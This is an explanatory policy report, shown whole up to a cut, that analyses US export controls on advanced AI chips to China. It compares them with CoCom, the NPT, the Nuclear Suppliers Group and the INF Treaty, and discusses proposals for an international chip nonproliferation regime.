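# Chip export controls and negotiated arms control: denying AI technology or agreeing limits on it

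## Export controls, denial regimes and arms control

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and of the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that oversees exports of goods with both civilian and military uses, issues the rules and decides on licences. Two administrations have tightened, loosened and rewritten the rules. The latest change came in November 2026, when BIS extended licensing to data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese firms.

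Some people compare chip export controls to the arrangements supplier states have used to keep nuclear and missile technology from other countries. Others ask whether the controls could lead to arms control, in which rivals agree to limit themselves and let each other check. Keeping chips from China requires cooperation among the countries that make chips, but not China's consent. A limit on what both the United States and China build would need China's agreement and a way to check that each side kept it.

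### Arms control and its neighbours

The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin gave arms control its standard definition in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or cut the political and economic costs of preparing for it. This includes tacit restraint, provided each side holds back in the expectation that the other will. It might even include an increase in weapons. Two rivals could both be safer with more missiles on submarines, for example, because these can survive a surprise attack and so remove the temptation to shoot first. But Schelling and Halperin insisted that the rivals must have a common interest and that it must be possible for each to return the other's restraint.

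Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons that states already hold. It need not be cooperative. The UN Security Council imposed it on Iraq in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War. Nonproliferation means preventing states or groups that lack a weapon or capability from getting it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 pursues that aim by consent. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, and the other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear plants.

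Denial has a similar aim, but the restricted states have not agreed to it. A group of suppliers, or one dominant supplier, withholds the technology from them. Examples are the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has coordinated nuclear export rules since India's 1974 nuclear test, and CoCom, the Western committee that ran the technology embargo on the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

Governments used both export controls and negotiated arms control to limit missiles in 1987. In April, seven Western industrial states announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which each would use its own licensing system to restrict sales of missiles and missile parts to others. The seven did not give up any of their own missiles. In December, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and both then began destroying the missiles it banned.

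### A negotiated and verified agreement: the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty was both an arms control and a disarmament agreement. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The treaty came into force on 1 June 1988, and by the deadline three years later the parties had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The limit was zero for both sides, so the Soviet Union, which had more missiles, gave up 1,846 and the United States 846.

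To verify compliance, each government first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and sites. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the counts. They returned to watch the missiles being burned, blown up or crushed, and again to confirm that a base had closed. For thirteen years either side could also inspect declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. At one factory in each country, Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, resident inspectors from the other side watched the gates and could examine any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that broke the range limit.

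By these definitions, the chip controls are denial, because the United States sets them, China has not agreed to them, and they don't limit what American companies may build. Officials have been open about the purpose. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier described export controls on chips as "nonproliferation tools", though whether that term fits is disputed.

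### How a US chip control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive branch its current powers over exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them through regulations that include the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number and a technical description. The most important classification for AI chips is 3A090. A company that wants to ship a listed item to a restricted destination must apply for a licence, and BIS may weigh the application case by case or start from a "presumption of denial". Most applications to sell controlled chips to China have faced that presumption, which makes the licence requirement a ban in practice, as Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston observe in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

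A second instrument, the Entity List, restricts sales to specific companies, institutes and people whose activities BIS judges contrary to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is on the list. Washington relied heavily on such listings before 2022. CSET found that the general list did not then cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, and that licensing officers approved most applications for the chip technology it did cover. Shell companies could buy on behalf of the Chinese military, so in October 2022 BIS moved to restrictions on China as a whole.

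BIS can also control items based on their intended use, and it can control services. Since October 2022, items that are not on its control list have needed a licence if the buyer will use them to make advanced chips in China. US citizens and companies have also needed a licence to help with such production, even if all the machines involved are foreign.

The foreign direct product rule, which BIS applies to goods made abroad with US technology, is the instrument with the longest reach. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, so a finished chip could go from Taiwan to Shanghai without entering the United States. If US software or equipment was used to make the chip, BIS can treat it as subject to US law and require a licence to ship it. In December 2024 BIS extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines containing any amount of US-origin circuitry.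 US-origin circuitry includes chips made on US machines, so by CSIS's reading practically every chip in the world now counts as American in origin.

### Why the H100 needed a licence and the H20 did not

BIS sorts chips by two numbers. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, set out the formula for the first, total processing performance (TPP):

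TPP = 2 × MAC speed × bit length

A MAC, or multiply–accumulate, is the basic step in a neural network. It consists of one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. The speed is in trillions of MACs per second, and the bit length is the number of bits in which the chip stores each number. Manufacturers usually quote speed in teraflops (TFLOP/s), trillions of single operations per second, which already includes the factor of 2, so TPP is teraflops times bit length. A chip typically runs about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so multiplying by bit length puts different formats on a common scale. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the highest value counts.

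The second number, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Using it extends the controls to small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

Nvidia made the H100, released in 2022, and the H20, its later chip for the Chinese market, from the same piece of silicon, which measures 814 square millimetres. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives their speeds at 8 bits as 1,979 and 296 teraflops. The sums are short:

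- H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP, and 15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4 density.
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368 TPP, and 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9 density.

A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any line of the test that BIS adopted in October 2023.

| Line of the test | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | Meets it | Does not |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | Meets it | Does not |
| TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92 | Above this band | Misses by 32 points of TPP |
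| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Above this band | Misses by 0.3 of density |

Nvidia designed the chips to fall just below the control thresholds. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, written as the H20 and two smaller chips were about to go into production, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". It calculated that one of the three would run large language models over 20% faster than the H100. This is possible because neither TPP nor performance density measures memory. The speed of a trained model usually depends on how quickly the chip can fetch data from memory, and the H20 kept very fast memory, at 4 terabytes per second according to Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*.

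### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The rule of 7 October 2022 was cruder, requiring a licence to sell a chip to China only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links between chips. Its A800 and H800 were otherwise close copies of the A100 and H100. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

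BIS closed that gap on 17 October 2023. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and a companion rule on manufacturing equipment dropped the link-speed condition, introduced performance density and widened the range of controlled machines. A later BIS press release, *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*, presents the two rules as reinforcing those of October 2022. Another change drew less notice at the time but has mattered a good deal since. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement applied to companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (states under a US arms embargo, including China) wherever they operated, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence just as its parent in Beijing did.

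The next round, on 2 December 2024, dealt mainly with China's ability to make its own chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment. BIS wrote in the abstract that the aim was to impair the production of advanced chips by "certain destinations or entities of concern". The 2024 rule also introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. A companion rule added 140 companies to the Entity List.

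On 13 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls aimed at China to the rest of the world. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also covered the weights, or learned parameters, of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorted countries into three tiers: close allies with few restrictions, arms-embargoed states with an effective ban, and everyone else, who faced quotas and paperwork that many of them resented.

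Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. They never had to, because the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, although the text remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. A less prominent measure issued the same week in January as the rule stayed in force. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires chip factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise.

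In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 did need an export licence after all. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory or link speed, which TPP leaves out, and wrote off $5.5 billion. In July the department reversed itself and promised licences, and in August President Trump called the chip "obsolete". By then the Chinese authorities had objected to the H20 on security grounds. They told companies not to buy it, and Nvidia stopped making it, as Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) recounts.

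The United States then loosened its controls further. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, a payment he called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, and so the same TPP of 15,832, but more and faster memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that Nvidia's best chip had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one it could sell to China before the decision, and 3.54 times afterwards.

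The policy took legal form on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An exporter may ship to China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to American customers, and must certify that the sales will not delay any American order. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are shipped. The Chinese buyer must screen its users, and the applicant must list any remote users in countries such as Russia and Iran. These conditions provide a kind of one-way verification, in which Americans check what a Chinese customer receives and who uses it. BIS said the conditions are also meant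 to keep the buying country's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. Brookings reported that Beijing had not allowed any H200 purchases by mid-May 2026.

After the AI Diffusion Rule was scrapped, some exporters were unsure whether the 2023 license requirement for Chinese subsidiaries abroad still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that it did, because it predated the rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) gives the requirement's start date as 17 November 2023.

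A Chinese company that could not buy an Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in a Malaysian data centre without the chip entering China, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* (2026) explains. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm, built a business on such rentals with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote-access rule, took effect when it was published on 19 November 2026. It has three main parts and a minor administrative provision.

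- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere, that will give companies based in China or another D:5 country "direct or indirect access to a significant volume of computing power". BIS will review applications case by case. The duty also falls on a data centre that takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.
- Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that they will be passed on. Companies with American parents are exempt if they meet reporting conditions.
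- Chip factories and packagers have fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled one, where the designer is in a restricted country.
- The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the threshold for "significant" at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several that operate as a linked whole. That is about 758 H100s, at a TPP of 15,832 each, which is a small cluster by the standards of companies that train leading models. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

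Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Public comments are open until 19 January 2027, so BIS may yet revise the details. In its press release, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS normally drafts such rules itself. Beijing denounced the rule as "economic coercion", according to the Associated Press, as cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

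### What Washington can do alone

The United States imposed the chip thresholds, the Entity List and the remote-access rule on its own authority, rather than through the multilateral regimes that most of its allies use to run their export controls. The closest fit among those regimes, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom, adds items only by consensus of its members, who include Russia. Its founding document also rules out action against any one state or group of states. The United States could act alone because American companies design the leading AI chips and the foreign factories that make them depend on American tools and software.

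The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and Japanese firms make other essential chipmaking tools. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment under their own laws. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July and the Dutch controls in September. Chinese buyers increased their purchases before the controls took effect. According to a *Financial Times* analysis cited by CSIS, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, compared with $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

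The allied rules are also narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former US official responsible for export controls, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the deal would not stop Dutch or Japanese citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, and that neither country would adopt anything like the Entity List's restrictions. Dutch and Japanese companies are allowed to sell or service some products that their American competitors are not.

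Taiwan's role is harder to classify. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States a legal claim over what TSMC ships, so TSMC's obligation comes from American law. But TSMC and its packagers are best placed to know who ordered a batch of chips, and the due-diligence rules of January 2025 and November 2026 require them to find out. Taiwan also has its own laws restricting its citizens from helping the Chinese chip industry, and CSIS considers it a partial exception among US allies because it has controls on advanced chips that apply to China as a whole.

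When an ally has not adopted similar controls, Washington has sometimes applied its own to that ally's firms. Since December 2024, South Korean firms have needed American permission to send certain high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment to China, even from factories in South Korea, though they could be exempted if Seoul adopts equivalent controls.

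## Nonproliferation or embargo: two readings of the chip controls

Researchers who accept that the chip controls are a form of denial disagree about which form. Some see the start of a nonproliferation regime, which would keep a dangerous capability out of unsafe hands and could in time admit any state that met its conditions. Others see an embargo on a rival, like the one CoCom ran against the Soviet bloc. The difference matters for what might come next because rivals can run a nonproliferation regime together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear exports from the 1970s. CoCom excluded Moscow and lasted about as long as the Cold War.

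### The case for a nonproliferation regime

Haydn Belfield, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, makes the fullest case for the nonproliferation reading. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes the October 2022 controls as the start of a "de facto non-proliferation regime" for the most advanced AI chips. Belfield accepts that the controls mainly aim to stop adversaries, particularly China, from buying or building such chips. But he thinks they also curb misuse of AI and already have what a wider regime would need, since the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them are all American allies or partners.

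Belfield would turn the controls into a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT. Under that article, parties may supply nuclear material and processing equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect and account for the material. An International AI Agency would take the IAEA's role. Members would sell large quantities of leading chips only to states that met the agency's standards for regulating frontier AI, meaning the largest and most capable models. A state that failed to meet the standards could buy again once it had changed its rules to comply.

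The members would first give each leading chip a unique ID and log every sale, which Belfield thinks would require reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Random audits would follow, and the last recorded holder would be held responsible for any missing chip. Manufacturers would then build in security features such as location checks. Members would wait until the last stage to cut off states that had not joined. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that enforce rules on their own use, sketches a similar arrangement, in which members follow common safety norms and jointly restrict what non-members can obtain.

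Belfield expects the agency to start without China, because of the hostility between Washington and Beijing, Beijing's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. He still considers his plan less antagonistic than the rules in force when he wrote, which offered China no route back to advanced chips. BIS has since opened a route by reviewing some sales to China case by case, but its conditions concern American supply and the identity of the users, not how China regulates frontier AI.

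*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nonproliferation in a narrower sense, proposing "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang the founder of Scale AI, a data company. A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the declared inventory, and tamper-evident cameras would cover the time between visits. Officials would also confirm that discarded chips no longer worked. A chip can find its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several landmarks, which is enough to show what country it is in. Changes to its firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could make it switch itself off in the wrong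 country.

They want to keep chips from terrorists and the rulers of small pariah states. To restrain China, they rely instead on deterrence, with each power threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and they advise the United States against trying to be the only country with capable AI. They hope China will come to guard its own chips out of self-interest, just as Washington helped Russia secure its uranium after the Soviet collapse out of self-interest.

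Their argument therefore supports a set of controls that does not yet exist. BIS wrote its thresholds and licensing tests with China in mind, and extended them to other countries largely because it feared that chips would reach China through them. Washington has pursued nonproliferation and embargo at the same time before. The Soviet Union sat in the Nuclear Suppliers Group while CoCom embargoed it, but these were separate bodies with separate lists. The chip controls have one list, and its main target is China, whose help Hendrycks and colleagues want.

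### How far chips resemble uranium

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and weapons designers generally want about 90%. Raising the share takes large plants and specialised equipment, so governments can limit the spread of bombs by watching the material and the machines. Training a leading AI model also takes a scarce physical input, advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. Belfield adds that chip production is more concentrated than the manufacture of nuclear equipment. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making a leading AI chip have between one and three.

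Supporters of the comparison concede several faults in it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, points out that chips do the processing, which makes them more like centrifuges than uranium. Chips are also harder for border officials to detect because they aren't radioactive. Once a company has published a model's weights, a person with moderate expertise can use the model without the computing power that training required, a problem nuclear suppliers have never faced an equivalent of.

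Bomb-grade uranium has very few legitimate buyers, whereas companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary business, and some capable chips are consumer goods. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, *Texas National Security Review*, 2025), which compares CoCom with the present controls, cites the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy is on the American blacklist, yet it obtained advanced Intel and Nvidia chips, versions of which were on sale on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Belfield argues that a regime could leave such goods uncontrolled, because leading AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. That works only as long as buyers cannot get the same result by linking many lesser chips, which Chinese firms have tried to do.

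Chips also go out of date. Uranium enriched to bomb grade in 1960 could still go into a bomb today, while a leading chip falls behind in a few years or less. Belfield counts this in a regime's favour, since a state can't stockpile enough chips to become independent and has to keep buying. But it also gives exporters a reason to sell. According to the Asia Society, supporters of letting the H20 and H200 into China have argued at each step that the chips were "deprecated", and that it was better to keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. It is hard to imagine a nuclear supplier offering a hostile state its older bomb-grade uranium for similar reasons, or taking a share of the price.

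The biggest weakness in the analogy with nuclear nonproliferation is that AI has no agreed forbidden use. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a country can run a light-water reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, the steps they regard as peculiar to bomb-making. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries that depend on this distinction. AI has no similar dividing line, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Belfield uses computing power as a stand-in, and would have governments look closely at any training run above 10^26 operations. Inspectors would then know which runs to examine, but the parties would still have to agree on what a run must not produce.

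*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, rejects the analogy. It argues that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its standing, whereas better AI adds to a country's power by degrees. It allows that superintelligence, if anyone built it, might change this. The commentary describes the nuclear regime as an "export cartel", which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. In its view, chips don't meet that condition, because smugglers already move them and Chinese firms may learn to make them. Controls can still give the country that imposes them time before others catch up.

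*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that the comparison can be useful despite such differences, because it helps to know that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The IAEA's method of tracking a scarce input through its supply chain may still work for chips. States accepted the IAEA because they agreed about the danger, and there is no equivalent agreement about AI yet. CoCom is a closer precedent for a policy of buying time against a particular country.

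### How CoCom worked

Britain and France led the negotiations that produced CoCom, after learning of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. By January 1950 the United States and eight other governments had agreed on lists of goods to keep from the East and had set up a committee of experts to manage the lists. CoCom eventually had 17 members, most of them NATO states, along with Japan and later Australia.

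CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris, changed the lists only by unanimous agreement and enforced them under their own laws. Casey (2023) explains in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, that the lists stayed secret and that the committee itself was secret until 1953, when American officials disclosed it to counter complaints in Congress that the allies were doing too little. Secrecy helped European governments that might have struggled to defend the arrangement at home, and it made Soviet retaliation less likely.

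The committee's strongest power was over exceptions. A member needed the consent of every other member to sell one of the most sensitive items to a communist state, so each could veto the others' sales. The United States' partners noticed that it both requested the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes. Another rule barred members from licensing a sale that a fellow member had refused, which gave each government some assurance that the others would not take the business it had turned down.

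Members never agreed on what the embargo was for. American officials often wanted to hold back the whole Soviet economy, and US exports to eastern Europe fell from $350 million in 1947 to under $10 million in 1952. The western Europeans depended more on trade with the East and preferred a short list of goods with clear military uses. From the mid-1950s they mostly got their way, although the list grew again after events such as the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

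CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996, took over its subject matter but few of its powers. Its 42 members, including Russia, share a common list of arms and dual-use goods, and each decides for itself whether to sell. Members cannot veto one another's sales, and a member that wants to make a sale another has refused need only consult that other member first. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are on the list, for example, but no member is obliged to keep them from China. Lind and Mastanduno write that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the shared information for intelligence gathering.

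### What went wrong with CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno call the Soviet and Chinese cases "strikingly similar", since in both the United States faces a rising rival, holds a technological lead and needs allies to protect it. American officials have described the purpose of the controls in ways that fit this comparison. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said export controls could "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities". Lind and Mastanduno find that CoCom's lists grew, controlled goods leaked and members quarrelled, and they expect the same to happen with the chip controls.

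CoCom's lists grew partly because civilian and military technology were hard to separate. During the 1970s American officials shifted their attention from finished products to the know-how behind them. A Defense Department panel argued in 1976 that even commercial computers should be controlled, because using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology. The department then listed critical technologies in about fifteen broad areas. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, including the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, and officials learned to err on the side of restriction as a result.

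Sullivan promised "a high fence" around a "small yard" of critical technologies, and Lind and Mastanduno predicted that the yard would keep growing. Since their study appeared in September 2025, Washington has expanded the geographical reach of the controls, as they predicted, by extending licensing to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. But it has also loosened the limit on chip performance, allowing much faster chips to go to China.

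The Soviet Union obtained controlled technology through theft and from willing sellers. By the early 1980s the KGB had about a thousand agents working to acquire foreign technology. In the most notorious sale, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in breach of CoCom's rules. The technology reached a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had propellers so quiet that NATO struggled to track them. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well".

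But it's difficult to say how much the embargo slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. His figure is for the whole lead, an unknown part of which was due to controls, and he had a stake in the programme. The department later put the lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later, and attributed the decline to Soviet acquisition of Western technology. Its estimate for the 1970s is hard to reconcile with Mountain's.

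Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economic system held the country back more than CoCom did. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process, so stolen technology seldom spread. Chinese firms compete in world markets and are much better at absorbing the technology they obtain, so Lind and Mastanduno expect leaks to harm the United States more than they did during the Cold War.

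The allies' worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. Washington imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign companies, including European ones with contracts for a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and a close ally of Reagan, complained, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The foreign direct product rule gives Washington similar power over Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms today.

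The allies also have more trade to lose now. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded about 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Kevin Wolf, the former export control official, and the analyst Emily Weinstein have called for a formal successor, "CoCom's daughter", to align allied rules. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal body would force allies to choose sides publicly, and some might refuse.

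### Five arrangements compared

| | Who consented | Whom it targets | What the holders give up | What the restricted states get | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–94) | The supplier states | The Soviet bloc, China and other communist states | Sales | No promise; occasional exceptions | Each supplier, with the others reviewing exceptions |
| NPT (1968) | Suppliers and restricted states that joined | All parties without nuclear weapons | The right to pass on nuclear weapons; they also promise to negotiate disarmament | Access to civilian nuclear technology and the promise on disarmament | The IAEA, mainly in states without weapons |
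| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1974) | The supplier states | No named state; buyers that do not meet its conditions | Sales to those buyers | Supplies, if they accept inspections | Each supplier, and the IAEA in the buyer's country |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Both rivals | Both rivals | Their own missiles in the banned range | The same sacrifice from the other side | Each rival's inspectors |
| Chip controls (since 2022) | The United States; some allies on chipmaking equipment | China above all, other arms-embargoed states and places that might pass chips on | Sales | No promise; case-by-case licences for some chips | BIS, exporters and American testing laboratories |

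In terms of consent, the chip controls resemble CoCom, though they have less allied agreement behind them than CoCom had. The H200 licences do not change this much, because CoCom also let controlled goods through. It granted thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, and the suppliers could refuse the next request whenever they liked. The NPT lets parties that keep their promises claim access to civilian technology, but an H200 licence gives a Chinese company no comparable claim to the next chip.

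The chip controls most resemble nonproliferation practice in how they check buyers. Suppliers ask who will use the goods and try to confirm it afterwards, much as nuclear suppliers do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies three abilities that the controls assume but do not provide: verifying use after a sale, detecting chips that travel through third countries, and stopping buyers from renting or assembling equivalent computing power elsewhere. BIS has since written a rule against renting, but an exporter or data centre still has to find out who its customer is. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) described the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that April, which would require companies to verify where their chips are. Even with that law, the checks would cover only American chips. No agreement allows anyone to count the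 chips China makes or those in American data centres.

### The Article VI objection

Article VI of the NPT commits every party, including the nuclear-armed ones, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Many states without nuclear weapons complain that the five nuclear powers have not kept this promise, but those states can still invoke it. From a disarmament standpoint, the chip controls are incomplete as nonproliferation because the United States has accepted no comparable obligation for AI. The controls set no limit on AI development by American companies, and one of their stated purposes is to keep the United States ahead.

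Belfield accepts that critics may make a version of this complaint and call his agreement an unfair divide between states that may hold a dangerous capability and states that may not. Early nuclear diplomacy suggests that the divide could also prevent any agreement with a rival. Hatz cites a 2025 study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and shared an interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until they reach a comparable understanding of the danger.

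One reply is that Washington could restrain its own laboratories, and that proposals for doing so already exist. Belfield's plan starts with American companies, which would notify the government and submit a risk assessment before a frontier training run, and might eventually need approval. Auditors would receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and officials could halt undeclared runs. Regulators could block the release of models that failed safety tests. Companies that rejected this oversight could not accumulate large numbers of leading chips, so Belfield's condition for foreign states would also apply to American firms.

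Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", another proposal in Hatz's review, would have participating states regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits, as well as withhold chips from outsiders. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, which would bind American developers too. A draft agreement on superintelligence would go further by limiting its parties' own AI development while denying chips to states that don't join.

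These remain proposals, and American policy has moved away from Belfield's starting point. When he wrote, an executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Domestic rules also differ from the commitment in Article VI. Belfield's rules would make American AI safer without necessarily limiting America's lead, because a laboratory that passed every safety test could still build the most powerful model in the world. Congress could also repeal them without breaking a commitment to any other country. If his agency started without China, American allies would do the checking.

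Restraint at home would serve as an Article VI for AI only if Washington owed it to other states, including China. Article VI of the nuclear treaty has no deadline and no inspectors, so the United States could match it by committing in writing to negotiate limits on frontier training that would apply to its own companies.

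## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the lessons India drew from it

Article VI is one of two promises in the NPT to states without nuclear weapons. The other, in Article IV, is access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries accuse the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) of breaking it. The suppliers formed the group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, yet in 2008 they made the largest exception to its rules for India, which had still not joined the treaty.

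### The 1974 test and the London meetings

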